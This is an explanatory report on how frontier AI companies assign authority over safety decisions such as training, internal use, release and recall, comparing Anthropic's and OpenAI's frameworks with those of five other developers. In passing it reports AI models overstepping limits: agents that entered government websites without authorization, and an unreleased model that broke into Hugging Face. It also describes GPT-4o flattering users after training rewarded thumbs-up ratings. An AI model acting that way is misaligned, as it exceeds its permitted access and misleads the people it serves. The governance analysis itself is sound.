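# Who decides on AI safety inside a company: the chief executive, technology chief, safety team and board

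## What safety decisions does an AI company make, and who could make them?

Safety governance at an AI company determines who may start, limit or stop work on a model that could do serious harm. The companies discussed here build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The harms they worry about include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act outside their instructions. Preventing these harms can mean holding back a product that customers would pay for, so whoever makes the decision is also deciding whether to give up revenue.

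### Six kinds of decision

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay announcing separate safety decisions about training a model, using one inside the company, and releasing one. Some of the coverage treated these as a single "delay".

The first decision about a model is whether to start a training run, or to let one continue. Amodei postponed the pretraining (the long initial stage of training) of Anthropic's next model from November to January. He said that no particular incident prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety progress by January fell short, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. OpenAI had interrupted training two months earlier, after disclosing that some of its agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) had entered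 government websites without authorization (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

An AI company needs to decide separately how its own staff may use a finished model, because they put it to work on the company's code and research, where it can do damage before any customer sees it. Anthropic limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to a statement by Amodei quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The company also set itself a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

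The safety decision that outsiders notice is whether to release a model. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted by Beaumont that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Such delays go back to the start of the industry's commercial phase. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was.

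A company can restrict what a model does or who may use it, rather than release it without limits or shelve it. Anthropic told prospective investors about guardrails and "trusted access programs" meant to block misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Such a program might let vetted security researchers use hacking abilities that are unavailable in the public version. Amodei included very strict filtering of biology questions in a list of costly choices he gave in reply to a critic, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

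The same list includes a refusal to sell to companies based in China, which is a decision about customers. A company can also accept a customer but refuse a particular use of its product. Anthropic would not let the US military use its tools in certain offensive operations, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to a Politico account relayed in Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

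The last decision is whether to withdraw a model after release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three options for a developer that still finds a risk unacceptable after adding safeguards: add more safeguards, halt deployment, or recall the model from the market. Suppose outsiders discover, a month after launch, a phrasing that gets past a model's safeguards and yields usable instructions for making a toxin. The company can repair the safeguard while the model stays in service, or it can switch the model off and break every customer product that relies on it. It has this choice only if it runs the model on computers it controls. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, other people have copies that nobody can recall.

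### The ordinary chain of authority

In an ordinary company, authority over all six decisions passes down a single chain. Shareholders elect the board of directors and can remove its members. The board oversees the company's affairs, and appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive hires the other senior managers, whom company law calls officers, and delegates part of the job to each.

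A head of safety who has the authority to delay a launch usually gets it from the chief executive, who can take it back. That authority is more secure if the board granted it and only the board can change it.

Some AI companies have changed the top of the chain of authority. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. This corporate structure lets directors choose a safer and less profitable course, but the affected public has no vote because only shareholders can elect or remove directors.

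Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill that gap. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and it holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a majority of the board. According to the same filing, a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary investors therefore have much less say than in the standard chain. The board still oversees the chief executive, who runs the company.

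### Who knows what, and what pays

The chief technology officer or chief scientist knows how training is going and what the next model will probably be able to do, and gains pay and standing when capable models arrive on time. Some companies have both posts and divide the work between them. The head of product knows what customers are asking for and what rivals are about to sell, and benefits when usage and revenue grow.

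Members of the safety team spend their time trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of models, so they tend to know the most about any particular risk. Their employer rewards them for finding problems and devising safeguards, but it often also pays them in shares, which gives them a financial interest in the company's success. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, staff who held valuable equity joined investors in pressing for his return, and he was back within five days, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

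A risk or safety officer knows how the test results compare with the company's written rules, and succeeds if the company keeps those rules and meets no surprises. At Anthropic, this is the Responsible Scaling Officer. The general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, knows what the company has promised in contracts and where it could face lawsuits, and gets credit when the company avoids trouble. That can include trouble with investors. During the OpenAI upheaval, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME.

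Members of a board's safety committee know what management reports to them and what they have learned elsewhere. Their rewards are fees, often shares, and their reputations. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's committee had two members in October 2026, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. People with such careers bring experience of regulated industry and government, but they depend on others for recent model test results.

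These incentives are typical of the jobs, but a company can change them. For instance, it could tie part of the product head's bonus to the safety record of the products the team ships.

### Five decision rights

Decision rights are the recognised powers a person or group has over a particular decision. There are five: to recommend, decide, veto, oversee and check afterwards. You cannot tell from a job title which of these its holder has.

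Suppose a company plans to release a coding model on Tuesday. On the Friday before, safety testers get the model to write working attack code in a handful of several hundred attempts. The head of product believes the existing filters will catch such requests. A reporter asks who is in charge, and a spokesperson replies that the safety team is responsible. The reply could mean any of the following.

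| Right | What the holder may do | What "the safety team is responsible" then means |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Give advice that someone else may reject | The team writes a memo against the launch, and the chief executive launches anyway |
| Decide | Make the choice that takes effect | The team itself chooses between Tuesday, a later date and no launch |
| Veto | Block a choice, without the power to order a different one | The model stays unreleased until the team signs |
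| Oversee | Follow how others decide, demand information and question them | The team sees every result and makes the product head defend the filters, but cannot stop the launch |
| Check afterwards | Examine a completed decision and report on it | The team finds out in July whether staff followed the rules in June |

Only with the right to decide or to veto can the team stop Tuesday's launch by its own authority.

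One body can hold several rights, and a company can change them without changing the body's name. In 2024, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations, with Altman among its members. That September, it replaced the committee with one of the same name that did not include Altman. The new committee oversees launches and can delay one until the company has dealt with the safety concerns, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*, so it has a veto for as long as the concerns last.

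Written policies can be as vague as the spokesperson was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of companies' safety policies, gave Anthropic 50% on whether it named an owner for every key risk. Anthropic's policy at the time created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer but didn't specify whether the officer owned all AI-related risks. The company scored higher, 75%, on procedures for go/no-go decisions because the policy set out who decides and on what basis.

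Checking afterwards gets the least attention of the five, and Anthropic's training delay shows why it matters. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run begin, and that Anthropic alone judges when the security work is good enough. The objection is fair as far as the public is concerned, but Johnson reported that Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to its models. They could provide the missing check if their access covers training schedules and they are free to publish what they find.

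### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Most leading companies have put some of these powers in writing in a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards they require and who approves going ahead. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a Californian nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Nine of the twelve included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Companies often revise their frameworks, and Anthropic has rewritten its own since that count.

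Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards or review once a model reaches them. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared has two levels. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. For a High model, OpenAI must have security controls during development and adequate safeguards before deployment. For a Critical model, it needs safeguards against the harm itself during development, even if it doesn't plan a release.

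So a threshold ties a test result to particular decisions among the six before anyone has a launch date to defend. Somebody still has to judge whether the model has reached the threshold, often from ambiguous results, and whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic has told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict, according to the summary of its filing in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

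### Knowledge in one place, power in another

The people best able to make those judgements seldom have the authority to act on them. A tester who has watched a model break out of its instructions can usually only make a recommendation. The chief executive or a close colleague normally decides, and the chief executive answers to a board for the company's revenue. Jan Leike, one of two safety leaders who left OpenAI in May 2024, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Altman conceded that the company had more to do, according to TIME.

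Anthropic is under financial pressure to release its models, because a model it holds back brings in no customer revenue to help cover its costs. Its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit. Hindustan Times figures put the cost of its arrangements with one supplier of computing power, SpaceXAI, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running.

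Investors do not always punish caution, though. WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay. This is weak evidence because, as Tech Trenches points out, a major index added the stock at the close of the same day, so index funds had to buy it.

Giving the decision to the people who know most about the risk might not solve the problem either. A safety team knows one kind of harm well, but it knows less about how a delay hurts customers or what a less careful rival will release in the meantime. It may also face few consequences for stopping a launch that would have been harmless.

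Researchers sometimes prevail. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its staff voiced concerns about the model. Jain explained the decision to the press, but her explanation does not show whether she could have imposed it on a chief executive who disagreed.

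## Who decides under the companies' own rules?

Anthropic and OpenAI both involve the chief executive in the final decision about a dangerous model. Anthropic's chief executive shares the decision with another member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). OpenAI's chief executive may reject the advice of an advisory group, and the board may then reverse the chief executive's decision. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have published shorter accounts, which mostly refer to councils or senior leaders without explaining how they decide.

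### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic makes its main safety decisions through a Risk Report. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date. It also covers any model in internal use that Anthropic has found could pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports described, because the model might sabotage important work or could automate AI research. For each threat, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, and it explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risk overall.

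Anthropic's own subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then check it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The drafters may revise the report in response, but Anthropic also sends the comments to the people who make the decision. They can then see if a reviewer thinks the draft understates a danger, even if the drafters disagree.

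The chief executive and the RSO then review the report and decide whether to approve it. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. The experts and the commenting staff can only make recommendations.

After approving a report, the chief executive and the RSO must promptly share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees can elect most of Anthropic's directors. They send their decision and the internal comments with it, but the policy does not require them to send external comments.

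Anthropic doesn't write a Risk Report for each launch, so it makes many decisions between reports. When it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of the new model. It must do the same within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks. The policy sets out no steps for drafting, commenting on or approving these analyses. For a launch between reports, the clearest source of authority is the RSO's general duty to approve relevant development and deployment decisions.

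Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in March and starts using a stronger model for its own research in April. The next full report might not appear until September. That report must explain how the company made the April decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given anything learned since. The board and the trust may therefore be checking a model that the company has already used internally for five months.

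### When the argument depends on rivals

The chief executive and the RSO approve Risk Reports, but the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve a report too if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models create much of the risk anyway.

Suppose testers find that a new model gives a small group useful help with growing a dangerous virus. If the report argues that Anthropic's filters stop almost all such requests, the chief executive and the RSO can approve it. But if the filters are unreliable and the report argues instead that three rivals already sell equally helpful models without filters, the board and the trust must approve it too.

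Anthropic gives no reason in the policy for treating this argument differently, but a good reason is that every developer can make it at once. If each points to the others and goes ahead, the total risk grows although nobody has judged it acceptable. The argument also depends on estimates of what competitors are about to release and how well they protect it, which outsiders find hard to check.

The exception has mattered more since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, because the company now has more occasion to base its arguments on what its rivals are doing. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It dropped that approach, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

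If a report relies even partly on marginal risk at a time when Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how far the comparison affected the conclusion. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. But the board and the trust vote only if the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, so a report could discuss competitors at length and still not need approval from either body.

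The policy contains no test for what counts as major. The RSO makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, so the RSO may decide whether the exception applies. If it doesn't, the RSO and the chief executive approve the report without anyone else. Directors or trustees who read the report could object that it relied on rivals more heavily than the RSO thought, but only after those two had approved it.

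Anthropic also has no written rule on what happens if the trust rejects a Risk Report. These reports mostly describe models that customers are already using, and it is unclear whether Anthropic would have to withdraw those models, delay the next one or produce a better report.

The policy also commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The commitment lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The policy does not specify who judges whether Anthropic has such a lead.

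### Outside review at the trust's request

Since version 3.2 took effect in April 2026, the LTBT has also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs the trust's approval, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The same update required Anthropic to brief the trust regularly.

Anthropic must commission a review, even if no one requests it, when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information important for judging the overall risk. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each declare that the omitted information is that important, so the chief executive cannot prevent a review by disagreeing.

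The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers can publish criticism of the report, subject to confidentiality, but they cannot stop a launch, and their comments may come too late to influence one. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It says it will work towards finishing the external review before the board and the trust consider the report, and that it may later make this a requirement.

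### What the RSO does

Anthropic describes the RSO as a member of staff responsible for implementing the policy, with duties that include:

- proposing changes to the policy when it needs them;
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the risk assessments;
- checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy;
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources;
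- receiving and dealing with reports that someone may have broken the policy;
- deciding how the policy applies when its meaning is unclear.

The RSO's duty to check contracts can make the other duties easier to carry out. If the sales team promises a large customer every new model on a fixed date, an RSO who later wants a delay will have to argue against a contract as well as a launch plan.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) helps write the rules, applies them, interprets them and hears complaints that colleagues have broken them. This puts one knowledgeable person in charge, but an employee who thinks the RSO approved a model wrongly might have to complain to the RSO. Anthropic therefore gives staff more than one person to complain to, including an executive who does not report to the RSO. Complaints about the RSO's conduct must go to at least one board member.

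The board also receives quarterly updates on possible breaches, and Anthropic must promptly notify it of a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

Staff can do some checking too. At least 200 employees must receive each Risk Report in full, and all staff with regular clearance get a version with few redactions. Before the July update, everyone with regular clearance was meant to see the full report, but Anthropic decided that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

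The policy does not specify who appoints the RSO, who can dismiss them or whom they report to.

### If the chief executive and the RSO disagree

Version 3.4 has no rule for settling a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. The natural reading is that both must approve, so either could veto. The RSO's separate duty to approve deployment decisions supports that reading. But if the chief executive can replace the RSO, he or she may be able to get around the RSO's veto by appointing someone who will approve.

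The policy doesn't require anyone to take a deadlock to the board either, though an RSO who refused to approve a launch could tell the directors.

A veto would also be less effective against a model already in use than against one awaiting release. If the RSO refuses to approve a planned launch, the launch presumably waits. But if the RSO refuses to approve a Risk Report because a model that customers already use seems too dangerous, the model remains available until somebody decides to withdraw it.

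### When Anthropic's board finds out

Anthropic's board used to hear about these decisions earlier. Under version 2.2 of the policy, in force from May 2025 until the February 2026 rewrite, staff wrote a Capability Report on whether a model was approaching a dangerous threshold. The chief executive and the RSO made the final decision, as they do now, but if they chose to proceed, they had to share the decision and the report with the board and the LTBT before moving forward. Under version 3.4, they share them promptly after approval.

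Neither version gives the board a vote on ordinary decisions, but the change affects what directors can do about a launch. If they hear about it on the Friday before it happens, they can ask for more tests or tell the chief executive to wait. If they don't hear until the following Wednesday, they have to ask the company to withdraw something customers have started using.

The chief executive and the RSO also have more to judge than they would have under the first versions of the policy, which attached specific lists of required controls to each safety level. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models and prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make for its safety. People may reasonably disagree about whether an argument is strong enough, which is less likely when they are checking a list.

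### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more sharply. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, then approves or rejects it. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the process.

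The SAG is a group of leaders from different parts of the company. Together with the head of the safety organisation, it oversees the framework's design and checks whether staff follow it. For each deployment the framework covers, it assesses the model's dangerous capabilities and the risk that would remain after safeguards, then recommends what to do and explains why. It can also recommend longer-term changes or investments that future models will need.

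The group makes a few decisions itself. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The SAG also has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, and a model outside the framework needs no SAG review.

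The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers agents that substantially advance the state of the art, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them. An existing model can be reviewed again if OpenAI significantly changes how people may use it, for example by publishing its weights.

Each covered model first goes through automated tests, and staff send the results to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The group can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, which might include laboratory biology experiments or attempts by experts to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model.

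If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also considers a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each one and how well they work. OpenAI noted that its two reports were similar to those in Anthropic's policy at the time. Anthropic has since moved to Risk Reports that cover many models together, while OpenAI's procedure still requires a judgement on each deployment.

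The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate. If it finds them inadequate, it may recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions, such as releasing the model only to trusted users. It aims to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. The chief executive or the designated person makes the final decision on whether to launch and accepts any remaining risk.

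### The limits on OpenAI's advisory group

The chief executive doesn't have to wait for the SAG. The framework allows leadership to make decisions without the group's participation and states that the SAG cannot "filibuster". One argument for this rule is that a committee that could block a launch by never finishing its review would have a veto nobody meant to give it.

But OpenAI could have solved that problem with a deadline. The provision is not needed for emergencies either, because the framework has a separate fast track in which the SAG reviews an urgent risk quickly and its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. The framework does not restrict when the provision can be used, so a chief executive facing an awkward recommendation a week before launch could use it.

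The chief executive or a designee also appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so if most members oppose a launch and the chair supports it, the chair's view can become the group's recommendation. The framework does not require dissenting views to be sent to the chief executive or the board.

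OpenAI's rules make it harder to hide a disagreement. The company keeps a record of the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information, so they could find out that the group had recommended delaying a model's release. For major deployments, OpenAI also commits to publishing its reasons for going ahead, although it may redact or summarise them.

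The board has final authority. The SSC can review decisions and require information from leadership, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course of action "where necessary". The framework sets no other condition on this power. In 2024, OpenAI gave the SSC the power to delay launches, but the framework's section on decision-making does not mention that power separately.

Under the framework, the SSC is meant to have "visibility" into the process, but nobody is required to inform it before a launch or within a set time afterwards. OpenAI's board has a stronger written power over ordinary launches than Anthropic's, but the power to reverse a decision is less useful if directors don't know it has been made. Anthropic has a clearer duty to tell its board what it has decided.

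### How OpenAI treats risks from rivals

OpenAI's own rules also allow it to adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and determine that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

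These conditions are more specific than Anthropic's, and they limit what OpenAI's chief executive may do. The chief executive still makes the final decision, as in ordinary cases, and needs no extra approval from the board. Anthropic brings in more decision-makers when it relies on this argument. The two approaches would work well together, since directors asked to approve a release because of what a rival had done would have conditions to test it against.

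The framework is stricter if a model reaches a Critical threshold, when OpenAI must halt the model's further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Leadership makes all final decisions under the framework, so the chief executive or designee would also decide when the company had done enough to resume, unless the board stepped in.

### OpenAI's 2026 changes

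In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of how the company governs deployments, so it leaves the roles of the SAG and the chief executive in place. It also gives the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the EU, oversight of serious risks for EU purposes, but no express power to stop a launch.

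OpenAI announced a larger change on 18 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had also concluded that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

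The company immediately announced one new requirement, that it must run monitoring software on all models at or above a certain level of capability during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The software checks the model's internal activity as the model produces each token, or fragment of text, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. According to Constantin, it adds about 20% to the computing required.

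The new requirement changes when the rules begin to apply. The 2025 framework concentrated on deployments, and OpenAI would review a model during development only if its forecasts suggested that the model could pose a severe risk before release. But forecasts can be wrong. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The new requirement still depends on an estimate of capability, but it applies to a whole class of training runs, so nobody has to judge each one dangerous first.

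OpenAI kept using the existing thresholds while it worked on the replacement. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical cybersecurity level and linked to the announcement of its April 2025 framework.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a further step, making structured safety documentation mandatory before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Developers in aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

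On 18 November, OpenAI set out its safeguards in three stages in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, the company relies on keeping models inside sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. When staff begin to use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. External deployment requires protection against misuse and misbehaviour on a much larger scale.

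The middle stage has its own risks. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the announcement, says staff can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, the company's code and its Slack messages. OpenAI has also built what it calls a Control Room. Within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction, it can stop further output from models doing research work.

These stages correspond to the decisions to train a model, use it internally and release it. For each, staff need to know who reviews the safety case, who can reject it and who can order a stop. The 2025 framework settles most of this by giving final decisions to the chief executive or a designee. That may work for a launch planned weeks ahead, but it suits an emergency stop less well. If a model starts attacking another company's computers at three in the morning, a system that can stop it in 35 seconds will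 help only if someone awake has permission to use it.

### Five other developers

Most companies say less about who decides. METR lists accountability as a common element of safety frameworks, but a framework may state only that the company intends to set up internal and external oversight. The five frameworks below date from 2025. Companies revise them often, so each description applies only to the version named.

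Version 2 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) named three bodies: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. When a model's test results reached an early-warning level, one or more such bodies would approve the response plan. A model with a dangerous capability could go on general release only after the "appropriate" governance body had found its safety case adequate. This amounts to a veto, but the framework did not specify which council would hold it in each case, or whether Google's chief executive could overrule that council. Google DeepMind published a third version in September 2025.

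Meta's Frontier AI Framework (version 1.1, February 2025) let a leadership team decide whether to approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Under the framework, Meta would not release a model it judged high-risk, and would stop developing one it judged critical. Meta did not name the team's members, so outsiders could not tell whether the team included anyone responsible for safety.

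Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) gave the final decision to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates. Staff would send them the test results and a recommendation, which had to argue that safeguards had reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. Because the officers could delegate the decision, the framework was less clear about who would judge this argument than about what it had to show.

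Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) was more precise about who must be told if a model exceeded a critical threshold. The evaluation team would report this to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice-president in charge of the team developing the model. Amazon's "senior leadership" would then review the safeguards and decide whether to launch. The framework did not define senior leadership or explain what would happen if, for example, the chief security officer objected to a launch that the senior vice-president wanted.

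xAI, which makes the Grok models, gave the least detail in its Risk Management Framework (August 2025). It intended to appoint "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular dangers, for instance one for weapons of mass destruction, one for cyberattacks and one for loss of control over a model. Naming an individual for each danger is useful, because staff then know whom to warn. But xAI did not specify whether a risk owner could stop a release, or who would make the final decision.

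### The rules compared

In the table, "not specified" means that the framework does not settle the point. A board may still have authority over the decision under company law.

| Company | Document and date | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary case | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Internal experts, with comments from other staff | Chief executive and RSO | Not specified | Board and LTBT, promptly after approval; at least 200 staff receive the full report |
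| Anthropic, when marginal risk plays a major role | Same | Same | Chief executive and RSO, with approval from the board and the LTBT | Board or LTBT can withhold approval | Same staff; board and LTBT take part in the decision |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | SAG | Chief executive or designee | Board | SSC has "visibility", with no set time |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 2, February 2025 | Not specified | "Appropriate" governance body | Not specified | Not specified |
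| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, February 2025 | Not specified | Unnamed leadership team | Not specified | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | Evaluation team reports results | "Senior leadership" | Not specified | Head of the model development team, chief security officer and legal counsel, if a model exceeds a threshold |
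| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

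## When safety and a launch conflicted, who made the call?

Companies often disclose what they decided about a risky model, and sometimes why, but rarely who decided. OpenAI released a flawed update in 2025, then delayed one model and cancelled the release of another in 2026. It publicly presented all three as company decisions and did not name the person who made them.

### A launch that testers doubted

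In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the update had reached the public.

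The problem began in training, where OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a man writes that he is leaving his job to sell a gadget he hasn't built yet, a reply that praises his courage will probably get more thumbs-up than one that asks about his savings. OpenAI later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

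Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although some of OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems.

In hands-on sessions, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The automated results were generally good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users. In the post-mortem, OpenAI called this "the wrong call".

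It is unclear who had formal authority over the launch. Under the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had revised ten days earlier, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. But the framework covers severe harms, which probably did not include an over-agreeable chatbot. OpenAI admitted that it reviewed general behaviour less formally than the dangers it already tracked. It wrote in its post-mortem that "we decided to launch", but did not name the person or committee that made the decision.

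OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not say how much the reversal cost. The update may have harmed users who took the model's encouragement as advice, and the company acknowledged that its safety work had not focused primarily on people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

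The mistake is easier to see in hindsight. Testers probably find something slightly odd in many harmless updates, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. But OpenAI could have held this update for a week to work out what the testers were reacting to, and it gave no reason why the launch couldn't wait.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user trials look good. It also added sycophancy to its pre-launch tests and said it would announce small updates along with their known limitations. The promise gives testers' doubts more weight, but OpenAI did not specify whose doubts count. If two out of twenty testers find a model strangely eager to please, someone still has to decide whether they have found a real problem or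 are expressing a personal preference.

### Grok's image tool

xAI's case is harder to reconstruct. In January 2026 people used the image tool in Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, and xAI tightened the tool's limits only after a public outcry.

xAI's written rules do not show who set the original limits. When the company gave examples of the dangers its "risk owners" were responsible for in August 2025, none involved images, and it did not say whether a risk owner could stop a release. Elon Musk ran xAI and could have set the limits himself, but that does not show that he did.

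### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview

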